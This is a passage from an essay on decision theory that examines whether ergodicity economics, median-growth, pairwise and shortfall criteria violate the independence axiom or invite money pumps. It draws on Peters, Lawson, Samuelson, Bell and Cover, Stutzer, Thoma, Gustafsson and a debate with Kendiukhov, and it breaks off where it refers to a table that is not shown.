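Let X be her wealth when compounding begins. If the later growth factors do not depend on X, the logarithm of her final wealth is ln X plus the sum of the later changes in log wealth. Her decision about the bet doesn't affect those changes, so she should choose the option with the highest expected value of ln X. She refuses to buy the bet for $4, because buying it gives a geometric mean of $90.42. If she already holds the bet, she would rather give it away at once, so she won't pay the trader to stay away either, and both pumps fail.

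The reply works, but it gives up the rule that current dynamics determine the function. During the additive stage she already uses the logarithm, because wealth will compound later. In effect, she maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth throughout, as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser might. She finds this single function by working backwards from the last stage. The theorem in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* does not supply it, because the theorem assumes that the rule governing wealth stays the same over time.

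Working backwards gives stranger advice if the stages come in the opposite order. Suppose wealth compounds for ten rounds and then changes only by fixed amounts, regardless of its level. Final wealth is then her wealth after round ten plus later gains, so under the last stage's evaluation function she should maximise her expected wealth after round ten. If the first stage offers ten flips of the coin that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, she accepts them all, because they raise her expected wealth from $100 to $163, even though the median result is $59. Few people who find the growth criterion attractive would expect it to recommend this because of a change that comes ten rounds later. If the dynamics keep alternating indefinitely, she cannot work backwards at all, because there is no last stage.

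### Unknown dynamics

Another commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* asks what the agent should do if she doesn't yet know whether her future bets will add up or compound. Suppose each is equally likely, and she can buy the bet of +50 or −40 for $4 before she finds out. Buying raises her expected wealth by 1 if gains add up, but lowers her expected log wealth by about 0.101 if they compound.

She might average these two numbers, get (1 − 0.101)/2, or about 0.45, and buy the bet. But the ergodicity transformation has no natural unit. She could equally well measure wealth in hundreds of dollars, so that a small gain at $100 adds the same amount to both functions. The first number is then 0.01, the average is about −0.045, and she refuses. The dynamics determine each function separately, but not how a gain in one compares with a loss in the other.

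If she keeps to one scale, she again maximises an expected utility, now over outcomes that record both her wealth and the dynamics, and so satisfies independence over lotteries on those outcomes. Kendiukhov regards this redescription as making the axiom true by definition. It still has some content, because she must use the same exchange rate between the functions in every problem. That rate expresses an attitude to risk that she cannot derive from the dynamics.

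She might also learn the dynamics from experience. Baumann and colleagues describe an algorithm that does this for a game in which an agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake on the coin, and the stake gains 50 per cent or loses 40 per cent. Wealth grows fastest, at about 0.6 per cent a round, when the agent stakes a quarter of it. A standard learning algorithm trained on the untransformed rewards learned a policy that lost money. Their algorithm first records how the size of the rewards varies with accumulated wealth, then constructs a function that evens out this variation. This is close to the formula v′(x) = β/b(x), with b estimated from data. The standard algorithm learned a policy that made money when trained on changes in this function.

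Evening out the fluctuations doesn't ensure that the drift is also constant, so the algorithm can produce a function even when no ergodicity transformation exists. It also needs a record of returns before it can estimate a function. Baumann and colleagues expect the function to vary with the agent's state and actions in more complex settings. If it varies with actions, two options at the same node may have values on different scales, and the agent would need a way to compare them.

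### Dynamics with no transformation

Many people have both a salary and savings. Suppose their wealth x drifts at the rate c + μx, where c is a constant wage and μx is the average return on savings, and its fluctuations are σx. With fluctuations of this form, a transformation exists only if the drift is a fixed multiple of x. Adding the wage violates this condition, so no transformation exists in this common case.

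If savings grow fast enough, the saver can still use the limiting growth rate of log wealth. As her savings grow without bound, the wage becomes negligible beside them, and the limiting rate is μ − σ²/2 whatever the wage is. But a criterion that depends only on this rate ranks a salary of $20,000 and one of $200,000 equally.

Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, asks what ergodicity economics recommends for a person who lives through youth, middle age and retirement. In each period she receives an income, decides how much to consume, and divides the rest between a safe and a risky asset. Standard economic theory can solve this problem given her utility function, her income and the asset returns. Maximising growth does not give a sensible answer, because a person who counted only the growth of her wealth would consume nothing. Toda concludes that ergodicity economics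 makes too few testable predictions to be a science. That conclusion goes too far, since the theory does predict that people's apparent utility functions will change with the wealth dynamics, and researchers have tested this in experiments. But the example shows that the theory cannot replace expected utility as a general guide to financial decisions.

### Bets under different dynamics

The lack of a common function raises a further problem, about completeness rather than independence. Suppose an agent with $100 must choose between a job that adds $10 to her wealth every round and a fund that grows her wealth by 0.1 per cent every round. The theory measures the job in dollars per round and the fund in log wealth per round. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* argues that the theory cannot rank the two options, because no single transformation suits both.

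Kendiukhov replied that one applies different transformations to the job and the fund. That gives the job a value of 10 and the fund a value of about 0.001, but these numbers measure different things, so they should not be compared directly. Someone deciding between a salary and a share in a business still has to compare the two, and is choosing between modes of repetition. This contradicts Peters and Gell-Mann's claim that "we do not get to choose the mode of repetition", which would mean that the comparison never arises.

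A better reply uses the theory's basic criterion, which compares wealth directly and needs no common transformation. The fund eventually overtakes the job and stays ahead, so the agent should prefer the fund. This answers the claim that the two are incomparable, but the advice has little practical use. The fund takes about 6,480 rounds to catch up, so if a round is a week, an agent who chooses it will be poorer for about 125 years.

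The criterion still leaves other pairs unranked. Suppose a single coin toss determines whether a risky fund grows or shrinks by 0.1 per cent a round for ever. The fund ends up ahead of the job on heads and behind it on tails, and neither probability gets closer to one over time. The agent has no preference between them, so her criterion allows her to exchange the $10 job for the risky fund. It also allows her to exchange the fund, before the toss, for a job that pays $9. She has then exchanged a job for one that is certainly worse, without ever choosing against her preferences. She could protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down, but her choice would then depend on options she no longer has.

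She can also avoid these gaps by choosing a date and one function of wealth at that date. At 1,000 rounds, for example, she would have $10,100 with the job and about $272 with the fund, so the job ranks higher under any increasing function. Choosing a date and a function restores completeness and makes her an expected-utility maximiser.

### Lawson's axioms

One attempt to give the theory an axiomatic basis includes a condition called independence. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, considers an agent with preferences over whole wealth processes, each of which specifies her wealth at every date for every way chance might turn out. The axioms are as follows:

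- Consistency: her preferences are complete and transitive.
- An Archimedean condition: if she ranks one process above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the best and worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if she prefers one process to another, she still prefers it after mixing the same third process into both in the same proportion.
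- Monotonicity: a process that always gives at least as much wealth is at least as good.
- Ergodicity: she ranks processes by the long-run average growth of some function f of wealth.

By the theorem, these axioms hold exactly when she ranks processes by the expected value of f, which equals the long-run average growth of f.

This does not prove that the theory satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because Lawson uses a different kind of mixture. In Lawson's equal mixture of two processes, the agent holds half of each, so her wealth at every date is the average of the two. In the axiom, an equal mixture is a lottery in which a coin toss decides which process she gets.

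The difference matters for anyone who uses the logarithm. Suppose one asset ends at $150 on heads and $60 on tails, and a "reverse" asset at $60 on heads and $150 on tails. The table compares the first asset with a guaranteed $96 by expected log wealth, expressed as a geometric mean.

| | With the first asset | With $96 for certain |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | $94.87 | $96.00 |
| An even chance of getting it or the reverse asset | $94.87 | $95.43 |
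| A portfolio of half of it and half of the reverse asset | $105.00 | $97.95 |

The certain $96 is better than the risky asset when each is held alone, and it is still better when each option is replaced by an even chance of that option or the reverse asset. The order changes when each option is combined with the reverse asset in a portfolio, because the two risky assets cancel each other's risk and leave a certain $105. An agent who maximises expected log wealth therefore satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom but violates Lawson's. Lawson notes that this axiom seems to restrict how diversification can affect preferences, but the restriction is severe enough to rule out the logarithm, the theory's own function for multiplicative dynamics. The conflict would disappear if mixing averaged the logarithms of wealth, but dividing money between two assets averages wealth itself.

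Lawson's agent also chooses only once, picking a process at the start. The agent never reaches a later node at which she might prefer another process, so the axioms cannot show whether she would keep to her plan if the dynamics changed. Lawson suspects that the ergodicity axiom is related to the temporal consistency axiom that David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed in 1978 for agents who choose repeatedly, but leaves investigating the connection for later work.

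## Criteria that rank plans by the chance of outperforming others

An agent who wants to finish ahead may have one of three aims. She may want to pass a benchmark that her choice does not affect, to rank high in a population, or to hold the plan that would probably beat the ones she turned down. The first two are forms of expected utility maximisation. The third compares plans in pairs, which is not a form of expected utility maximisation and can give her cyclic preferences.

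### Benchmarks and populations

Suppose a fund manager cares only about a bonus he receives if his fund ends the year above $110 million. His utility function then steps from 0 to 1 at $110 million, so he satisfies independence and is dynamically consistent.

His attitude to risk depends on whether he is above or below his $110 million benchmark. Late in the year, he prefers a one-in-three chance of $111 million, and otherwise nothing, to a certain $109 million. Once he has $115 million, he avoids any bet that could take him below $110 million, but he would not mind giving $4 million to a trader, because his utility would stay at 1. Browne (1999) analysed the harder case of an investor whose benchmark moves at random, and connected such goals with particular utility functions.

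Rank in a population works similarly. If F(w) is the share of people whose wealth is below w, an agent who ends with wealth W stands at percentile F(W). Her expected percentile is E[F(W)], which is an expected utility with the population's distribution function F as the utility function. F is steep wherever many people have similar wealth, because a small gain there moves her past many of them.

Suppose an agent who maximises her expected wealth percentile has $100 and can flip a fair coin once, multiplying her wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. In one town, 20 per cent of people have less than $60, 70 per cent have less than $100 and 80 per cent have less than $150. She refuses to flip, because flipping would lower her expected percentile from 70 to 50. In another town, the three figures are 10, 20 and 90 per cent. She accepts there, because flipping would raise her expected percentile from 20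 to 50.

If only first place counts and she faces n independent rivals from the same population, her chance of winning is E[F(W)ⁿ]. This is also an expected utility, and it favours risk more as n grows. Suppose the rivals' wealth is spread evenly between $0 and $200, and she can bet her $100 on a fair coin that wins $50 or loses $60. The bet lowers her chance of finishing first from 50 to 47.5 per cent against one rival, but raises it from 0.2 to 3.8 per cent against nine.

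These results assume that the other people's wealth doesn't depend on what she chooses. If her rivals copy her, for example, she has to include their wealth in the description of each outcome.

### A cycle of three plans

Under the pairwise rule, an agent prefers one plan to another if the first is more likely to end ahead than behind. For example, she might choose among three plans, each of which independently multiplies her wealth by one of three equally likely factors.

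| Plan | Possible factors | Average factor | Average log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 1.426 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 1.290 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 1.551 |

Any two plans have nine equally likely pairs of results. A beats B in five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1 and its 9 beats all three of B's results. B beats C in five, because its 6 beats 3 and 5 and its 8 beats all three of C's results. C beats A in five, because its 3 beats 2 and its 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, since the preferred plan in each pair has a 5/9 chance of winning. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) notes that such cycles, which mathematicians call the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, go against intuition and common assumption.

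A trader can exploit the cycle. Suppose the agent has $100 in plan A, and the trader charges 1 per cent of her stake for each swap. She moves from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. She accepts each swap because the new plan still finishes ahead in the same five pairs after its factors are reduced by 1 per cent. She ends up back in A with $97.03. Plan A would have paid her $200, $400 or $900, and it will now pay $194.06, $388.12 or $873.27. Because the rule doesn't depend on how far ahead a plan finishes, the trader could have charged 11 per cent a swap, and she would have lost almost 30 per cent of her stake.

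An agent who plans ahead would not make the full circle of trades, but the trader can still charge her at the start, as the dean charges the far-sighted candidate. She pays him 1 per cent to leave her with A, because she foresees that she would otherwise accept his later offer of B.

Brandl and Brandt (2017) defend rules of this kind in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*. They quote the decision theorist Peter Fishburn's complaint that a money pump "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world. The complaint is weak here because the agent's own rule ranks more money above less, and she ends up with less whichever factor A delivers.

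Brandl and Brandt also argue that an agent who can randomise still has a best option and no reason to trade it away. Here she would roll a fair die to choose between A, B and C, which gives her an equal chance of every factor from 1 to 9. This mixture ties with each of the three plans, so she won't pay to exchange it for any of them. But this protects her only until she sees the result. If the roll picks A, she then prefers C, and the trader can start again. To prevent this, she must either be unable to trade after the roll or resolve not to.

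### Samuelson's argument

Paul Samuelson had raised the same difficulty decades earlier, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He describes offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred, because he would then be almost sure to come out ahead. Samuelson asked what principle could support this answer, and considered the axiom that one should choose whichever option "will more probably leave you better off".

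The axiom recommends the hundred tosses, which give the colleague a more than 99 per cent chance of coming out ahead. But it also recommends two tosses, which he said he would refuse, and a bet that wins $1 million with probability 0.51 and loses $1 million with probability 0.49. Samuelson thought few people able to take such a bet would do so.

He then showed that the axiom is intransitive. As an illustration, suppose X wins $10 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses $1,000, Y is no bet, and Z loses $10 with probability 0.51 and otherwise wins $1,000. X beats Y and Y beats Z, each with probability 0.51. But if X and Z are independent, X beats Z only when the small gain and the small loss occur together, with probability 0.51², or about 26 per cent. Z therefore beats X 74 per cent of the time. Such a cycle arises whenever a small advantage in probability accompanies a large difference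 in the amounts, so it does not require carefully designed dice.

Samuelson also proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth he might reach must refuse any fixed number of tosses. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Whatever has happened so far, such a person would rather stop than take it, so adding it can only make the sequence worse. His colleague could accept the hundred tosses only if he gave up expected utility or would take a single toss at some of those levels of wealth.

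### What the pairwise rule violates

The pairwise rule violates transitivity. It may also violate independence, depending on how the agent compares mixtures. The rule is a special case of assigning utilities to pairs of lotteries, which Brandl and Brandt describe as a generalisation of expected utility that requires neither axiom.

Suppose she compares an even chance of A or C with an even chance of B or C. If separate coins decide the two mixtures, the mixture containing B finishes ahead with probability 17/36 and the one containing A with probability 16/36. She preferred A to B, so adding C has reversed her preference. This happens because the coins sometimes match A or B against C, which usually beats A but usually loses to B.

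If the same coin decides both mixtures, A is compared only with B, and C only with itself. The mixture containing A then finishes ahead with probability 5/18, against 4/18 for the other, so she still prefers it. In a decision tree, the outcome of a chance node doesn't depend on her plan, so the same coin is the natural assumption. She then prefers the plan for A to the plan for B at the start, and still prefers A at the node. With only two options, her preferences are therefore consistent over time, unlike those of the agent who maximises the median.

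Her difficulties start when the third option is added. Suppose she considers each choice on its own. If she chooses between A and B and then between the winner and C, she ends with C. If she chooses between B and C first and then between the winner and A, she ends with A. The same three plans are available in both cases, so her behaviour violates Hammond's requirement that only the feasible lotteries matter.

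### What repetition does

Now suppose the agent must pick one plan and follow it in every round, with all her wealth at stake. The plans have different average logs, so by the law of large numbers, the plan with the higher average eventually wins each pairwise comparison. The order becomes C, A, B.

| Rounds | A ahead of B | B ahead of C | C ahead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 51% (behind 42%, level 7%) | 41% | 58% |
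| 10 | about 64% | about 20% | about 71% |
| 100 | about 89% | under 1% | about 96% |

The cycle disappears after two rounds because C now beats B. B's factor of 1 makes little difference in a single contest, which B would have lost anyway, but over two rounds it also lowers B's product.

Repetition removes the cycle only among plans that never switch options, so it helps only an agent who cannot switch along the way. When one round remains, all three options multiply the same current wealth, so an agent who can switch faces the original cycle and the trader can run his pump. She can find the same cycle before play begins by comparing plans that use C until the last round and then A, B or C.

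Plans with equal average logs are another exception. The law of large numbers does not determine which will lead, and the chance that one leads another tends to one half. Consider three funds whose results depend on whether the economy is weak, normal or strong, each with probability one third.

| Fund | Weak | Normal | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 2 |

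All three funds offer the same lottery, so an expected-utility maximiser who cares only about her wealth is indifferent between them. But D beats E in two of the three states, E beats F in two, and F beats D in two. Because the table is symmetric, D's odds of beating E over any number of rounds are the same as E's of beating F and F's of beating D. Whenever those odds are not exactly even, the ranking forms a cycle in one direction or the other, though the margin shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

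The example also shows how much correlation matters to the pairwise rule. If the three funds were independent, each contest would be a tie. Correlation can strengthen a cycle or remove it, as it does for the original plans in a single round.

| How the results of A, B and C line up | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A wins 5/9 | B wins 5/9 | C wins 5/9 |
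| (2, 1, 3), (4, 6, 5) or (9, 8, 7) | A wins 2/3 | B wins 2/3 | C wins 2/3 |
| (2, 8, 7), (4, 6, 3) or (9, 1, 5) | B wins 2/3 | B wins 2/3 | A wins 2/3 |

In the last row B beats both others and A beats C, so the agent has a consistent order. Each plan's own lottery is the same in all three rows. An agent who uses the pairwise rule therefore needs to know how the plans' outcomes are related, even though she will hold only one plan.

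### The claim that growth maximisers are sure to win

Over a long horizon, the pairwise rule and the growth criterion usually agree. Peters and Hulme make a stronger claim for growth in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility* (2025). They argue that agents who maximise growth are guaranteed more wealth in the long run than agents who maximise expected utility, and therefore more utility, since utility rises with wealth.

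Their example is an investor who divides her wealth between cash that earns nothing and a risky asset with average return μ and volatility σ, and who can borrow without interest. Her wealth grows fastest when she puts a fraction μ/σ² of it into the asset. An expected-utility maximiser with power utility, w^(1−η)/(1−η), invests 1/η times that fraction. With their values of 5 per cent for μ and 20 per cent for σ, the growth maximiser invests 125 per cent of her wealth, borrowing the extra quarter, and an agent with η = 2 invests 62.5 per cent. The growth maximiser's log wealth grows at an average rate of 3.1 per cent a year, compared with 2.3 per cent for the other agent.

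The underlying theorem, due to Breiman, is that the growth maximiser almost surely moves ahead permanently at some date. But that date varies from path to path and has no upper limit, so she may still be behind at any date fixed in advance. Peters and Hulme acknowledge that she can finish behind in a finite simulation. For their example, the table gives the chances and each agent's expected utility, calculated with the η = 2 agent's utility function, 1 − 1/w, where w is wealth. Both agents start with wealth of 1.

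| Years | Chance that the growth maximiser is ahead | Expected utility of the growth maximiser's plan | Expected utility of the η = 2 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% | 0 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 73% | 0 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0 | almost 1 |

After 1,000 years the growth maximiser is almost certainly richer, yet by this measure her plan is worth no more than keeping everything in cash. On typical paths both agents are so rich that their utilities are close to the maximum of 1, and the growth maximiser's advantage in utility is less than one ten-billionth. On a few very bad paths her wealth is close to zero, so 1/w is enormous, and the resulting loss of utility cancels everything she gains on the other paths.

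Peters and Hulme are therefore right that the cautious agent will almost certainly end with less utility. She may still have chosen well by her own standards, because she gives up a negligible amount on nearly every path in return for a great deal of protection on a few. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), Samuelson had already granted that the log maximiser will beat him "with odds that go to one". Ross (1999) sets out the objection that convergence in probability is too weak to support the conclusion that every utility function except the logarithm is irrational.

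The claim has more force against agents with η below one half. They borrow so much that their wealth almost surely shrinks towards nothing, and their expected utility comes from a few extremely lucky paths. Kelly and Samuelson disagreed about whether an agent should give such paths any weight, and the chance of finishing ahead doesn't settle that question.

### Bell and Cover's contest

The log-optimal portfolio, which has the highest expected log wealth, can also be defended for a single round. In *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (1980), Bell and Cover studied a game in which two investors start with equal capital and each wants to end with more money than the other. They showed that the log-optimal portfolio is part of the solution. In *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (1988), they extended the result to every game in which a player's payoff never falls as the ratio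 of her wealth to her rival's rises.

The log-optimal portfolio does not win the original contest by itself. Suppose the only investments are cash and a ticket that multiplies the stake by 1.01 with probability 0.99 and otherwise pays nothing. The ticket loses money on average, so the log-optimal portfolio is all cash. Yet a rival who buys the ticket finishes ahead 99 per cent of the time. If he reinvests everything in a new ticket each round, he remains the favourite for 68 rounds, after which he is more likely than not to have lost everything.

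In Bell and Cover's solution, the player gambles before investing. She exchanges her $1 for a random amount drawn uniformly between $0 and $2, and puts it all into the log-optimal portfolio. This gives her at least an even chance against any rival.

1. Let S* be the result of $1 in the log-optimal portfolio and S the result of $1 in any other. Then E[S/S*] is at most 1. If it were higher, moving a little money into the other portfolio would raise expected log wealth, and the original portfolio would not have been optimal.
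2. The rival finishes ahead only if the player's random amount is below V, his final wealth divided by S*. For an amount spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of this is V/2, or 1 if V exceeds 2. The average of V is at most 1, even if he gambles fairly as well, so his chance of winning is at most one half.

Against the ticket, the rival now wins with probability 0.99 × 1.01/2, or just under 50 per cent. The gamble stops him from winning nearly every time by risking an occasional disaster to finish a cent ahead. Bell and Cover also let the players see their investment results before gambling, and the same strategy still secures an even chance.

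The gamble is fair in dollars, but it lowers expected log wealth by 1 − ln 2, or about 0.307. A log maximiser would dislike this as much as losing 26 per cent of her money for certain, so she would refuse the gamble even though the contest requires it. The gamble doesn't affect her limiting growth rate, because she takes it only once.

Cover, in *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory*, describes the solution to short-term competition between two investors as a randomised version of the log-optimal portfolio. Stiffelman (2026), in *Investing is Compression*, leaves out the randomisation and calls log-optimal investing objectively optimal, partly because it is "competitively optimal, even over the short term". Without randomisation, the short-term result holds only for some payoffs, such as the expected ratio of the two investors' wealth, which gives neither investor a reason to randomise.

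Bell and Cover suggest that their theorem may partly answer Samuelson's worry about intransitivity, since comparing portfolios by their expected ratios selects the same best portfolio as comparing expected logs. This result identifies the best choice when the agent can hold any combination of the available assets, but it does not give her a consistent pairwise ranking of A, B and C when she can hold only one.

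### Avoiding a shortfall

A fund manager may care more about keeping up with a benchmark over many years than about beating a particular rival. In *A Large Deviations Approach to Portfolio Analysis* (2000), the economist Michael Stutzer considered managers who fear earning a lower average return than a benchmark set by their trustees. If a portfolio's expected growth rate is above the benchmark, the chance of a shortfall after T rounds falls towards zero roughly as e^(−DT). Stutzer proposed ranking portfolios by the decay rate D.

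Stutzer, in *Portfolio choice with endogenous utility* (2003), showed that the ranking leads to the choices of a power-utility maximiser. To see why, let R be the factor by which a portfolio multiplies wealth in one round and b the factor needed to meet the target. For any positive θ, and with independent rounds,

chance of a shortfall ≤ (E[(R/b)^(−θ)])^T.

The bound holds because (W_T/b^T)^(−θ) is at least 1 whenever wealth, starting from 1, falls short of b^T. Large deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare averages shrink, shows that the best choice of θ gives the true rate of decay. The manager therefore picks the portfolio and θ that minimise the expectation. At that θ, the portfolio is the one a power-utility maximiser with η = 1 + θ would choose. The calculation determines η, so the manager doesn't specify it in advance.

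Slides from the University of California, Irvine, *Growth-Optimality against Underperformance*, apply this to an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.6, with a target of 0.6 per cent a round. The solution is to stake 10.9 per cent of wealth each time. She then meets the target if she wins 55.5 per cent of her bets. Any other fixed stake requires more wins, and Kelly's stake of 20 per cent requires 56.5 per cent. Over 1,000 bets, her chance of missing the target is about 0.2 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for Kelly's gambler.

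| Chance of winning each bet | Target per round | Stake | η that would explain the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 17.2% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 0.6% | 10.9% | 3.9 |

A higher target makes her look less averse to risk, and *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* derives this relation more generally for investors who want to exceed a target. She also looks more averse to risk when the odds improve. If her chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, she doesn't raise her stake, because 10.9 per cent is still the stake that needs the fewest wins to beat her target. A power-utility maximiser with η fixed at 1.8 would double the stake to about 23 per cent. As Stutzer stresses, the investor's risk aversion depends on the investments available to her, contrary to the usual assumption.

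*Long time asymptotics for optimal investment* (2014) describes such criteria as objective and free of preferences because they don't require a utility function in advance. But the investor still has to choose the target, and the table shows how much depends on that choice.

Her changing η does not by itself show that she violates independence. Over a fixed number of rounds, the chance of avoiding a shortfall is the chance of beating a fixed benchmark, so she maximises the expected value of the same step function whatever the odds. The power function only describes which portfolio she picks from one set of investments and is not her utility function for all lotteries.

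Ranking plans by decay rate does violate independence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she follows a plan whose shortfall chance decays at 0.004 a round or one where it decays at 0.001. Over many rounds, nearly all the remaining chance of a shortfall comes from the worse plan, so the mixture's rate is 0.001. Replacing the better plan with one that decays at 0.003 leaves that rate unchanged, so she is indifferent between the two mixtures even though she strictly prefers the 0.004 plan to the 0.003 plan. Eden and colleagues therefore call Stutzer's criterion a non-expected-utility criterion that is equivalent to power utility in the long run.

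The two versions also lead to different bets partway through. With one bet left, an investor who maximises her chance of meeting the target by that date stakes whatever she needs to reach it, which is 5 per cent of her wealth if she is 5 per cent short and 80 per cent if she is 80 per cent short. If she has already passed it, she need not bet. An investor who ranks plans by the decay rate stakes 10.9 per cent in all three cases, because no finite shortfall or surplus affects the limit.

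## Whether sticking to a plan is a defence

The agent who ranks plans by median growth lost money to one broker when she ignored her later choices and to another when she foresaw them. She lost nothing when she settled on a plan and carried it out. If it is rational to carry out a plan in this way, an agent can violate independence without losing money, and growth or rank maximisers who do so have a defence against the money-pump argument.

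### The case for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out the theory of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He argues that an agent should judge a way of choosing by how well it serves her own aims, and that resolute choosers do better by that test than sophisticated ones.

The median-growth agent has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a node where option A doubles her wealth, while option B triples it with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If she is resolute, she follows the plan to choose A, which she ranked highest at the start. If she is sophisticated, she either ends up with the plan to choose B or pays a broker a tenth of her wealth to bind her to A. Paying leaves her poorer than the resolute agent whatever happens, so one can prefer the resolute agent's result without taking a view about risk.

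Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that whether such an agent may choose A at the node, despite preferring B there, depends on the agent's ends. If the agent ultimately cares only about outcomes, here her final wealth, then her ranking of lotteries is a way of pursuing wealth, and more than one ranking may be reasonable. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and must decide whether to give up 40 of them for an even chance of 100. Neither choice clearly serves his desire for cookies better. If both are reasonable, he can rationally choose the one he likes less, and he has good reason to do so when it saves him a certain loss. In the same way, the median-growth agent can take A at the node and avoid paying the broker's fee.

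Thoma argues that if her attitudes to lotteries are instead ends in themselves, we can't criticise her for paying the broker, and we also lose our grounds for criticising much stranger choices. Someone who valued certainty enough for its own sake could take a sure $90 over a bet that pays either $100 or $110.

Thoma's defence of sticking to a plan suits an agent who regards maximising the median as one of several acceptable attitudes to risk. It suits ergodicity economics less well, because Peters and his colleagues derive the growth criterion from the wealth dynamics, which leaves the agent little freedom to choose another attitude.

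### Risks already borne

McClennen's agent may have to act against the preference she would have if she looked only at the options still open. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Mark Machina (1989) denied that an agent who violates independence should look only at those options. He wrote that a risk she ran that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant.

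On this view, the median-growth agent at the node still counts the branch she has just escaped, a 40 per cent chance of gaining nothing. With that branch included, A has a median of 2 and B has a median of 1, so she prefers A, as she did at the start, and carries out her plan willingly. She is dynamically consistent but gives up separability.

Suppose a parent tosses a coin to decide which child gets the car, and the son wins. The daughter can point out that the parent prefers tossing a coin to simply giving him the car. If past risks did not count, the parent ought to toss again, and again after every later toss. The parent can answer that the daughter has had her chance, which shows why it can seem natural to count past risks.

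But if the outcome records that the son won a fair toss, an expected-utility maximiser who cared about fairness would also hand over the keys. The median-growth agent wants only wealth, and the branch she escaped has no effect on the wealth that A or B will give her. Thoma finds it implausible that an agent should keep judging her later choices by the lotteries she faced at the start. Machina's view makes the median-growth agent consistent, but someone who doubts that the escaped branch matters will want a further reason to count it.

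### Growth maximisers as naturally resolute

In *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov argues that an agent who maximises the growth of her wealth over time is resolute by nature. She evaluates the entire wealth process at the start, chooses a strategy, such as staking a fixed fraction of her wealth on every bet, and follows it. If she planned to bet by Kelly's rule, she does so, and a trader finds no gap between her plan and her conduct. Kendiukhov applies this conclusion to AI systems too, and holds that expected utility theory does not describe them or a possible superintelligence well.

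Elliott Thornley answered with an objection from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*. A resolute agent may reach a node where her plan no longer looks best. If she still prefers to depart from the plan, following it means acting against her own preference, which seems irrational. If she doesn't, because adopting the plan has changed her preference, she has escaped the pump by giving up the preference she set out to defend.

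Suppose the median-growth agent prefers B at the node but takes A. She might defend this by saying that A is part of a plan that was better than having no plan. Gustafsson grants that this was a good reason when she adopted the plan, but at the node her alternative to A is B, which she prefers. Since her preferences should already reflect everything she cares about, he sees nothing else that could justify choosing A.

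Suppose that adopting the plan makes her prefer A. Gustafsson says that in this case "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because if an agent must replace her preferences to avoid being pumped, there was something wrong with them. He adds that changing one's preferences is itself an option, so the decision tree should include it, and someone can then attach a cost to it. If the change cost the median-growth agent more than half her wealth, planning to make it would have a median below 1, so she would do better to keep her preferences and end up with B.

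She might reply that she values keeping to a plan for its own sake, or that she hates being exploited. Gustafsson thinks both attitudes are irrational. Her reasons for the plan no longer apply at the node, and having once adopted it gives her no new reason. Likewise, an opportunity she has already lost is a sunk cost. His answers limit what an agent may rationally care about, and he acknowledges that a purely formal decision theory would impose no such limits. An agent who insists that she values keeping to her plans can therefore resist his argument. But whether she keeps to them is then part of her outcomes, and her preferences over those outcomes may satisfy independence.

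### Preferences over a whole trajectory

Kendiukhov calls the dilemma powerful but thinks the growth maximiser avoids both halves. At every node she prefers whatever strategy gives her trajectory the fastest growth. Since this preference never changes, she neither acts against it nor revises it. In his view, she seems to act against her preference only if one assumes that, at a node, she must really prefer the action with the highest conditional expected utility.

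Whether this works depends on what "trajectory" means. If it means the path the agent actually lives through, her preference at a node depends on what has happened to her and what still can, but not on unrealised branches. If such a preference agrees with her plan in every decision tree, Hammond's theorem implies that it satisfies independence. She would then follow the plan even if she were naive or sophisticated, so she does not need to be resolute.

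"Trajectory" may instead mean the whole tree, including branches that can no longer occur. The median-growth agent has a stable preference over trajectories in this sense, since at the node she still ranks the original plan for A above the original plan for B. But so does anyone whose tastes don't change. The woman who likes certainty still ranks a one-in-three chance of $3 million above a two-in-three chance of $1 million when she abandons her plan and takes the certain million. She can no longer have either lottery, so Gustafsson can ask again why her ranking of them should decide what she does now. The answer has to come from something like Machina's view of past risks, not from the stability of her ranking.

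At the node, B has a median of 3 and A a median of 2, so the agent's own criterion, applied to the options still open, favours leaving the plan. The conflict therefore doesn't arise from judging her by expected utility.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their plans. To settle the matter, the commenter asked Kendiukhov for an example of a node where a fresh evaluation would favour departing from the plan but the growth maximiser follows it anyway.

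If an agent maximises expected log growth, a plan that is best at the start is still best at every node the agent can reach. So the Kelly bettor, Kendiukhov's main example, is consistent because she maximises an expected utility.

Such nodes exist for median growth. Options A and B are the same throughout the table, and only the chance of reaching the node changes. If she doesn't reach it, her wealth stays at 1.

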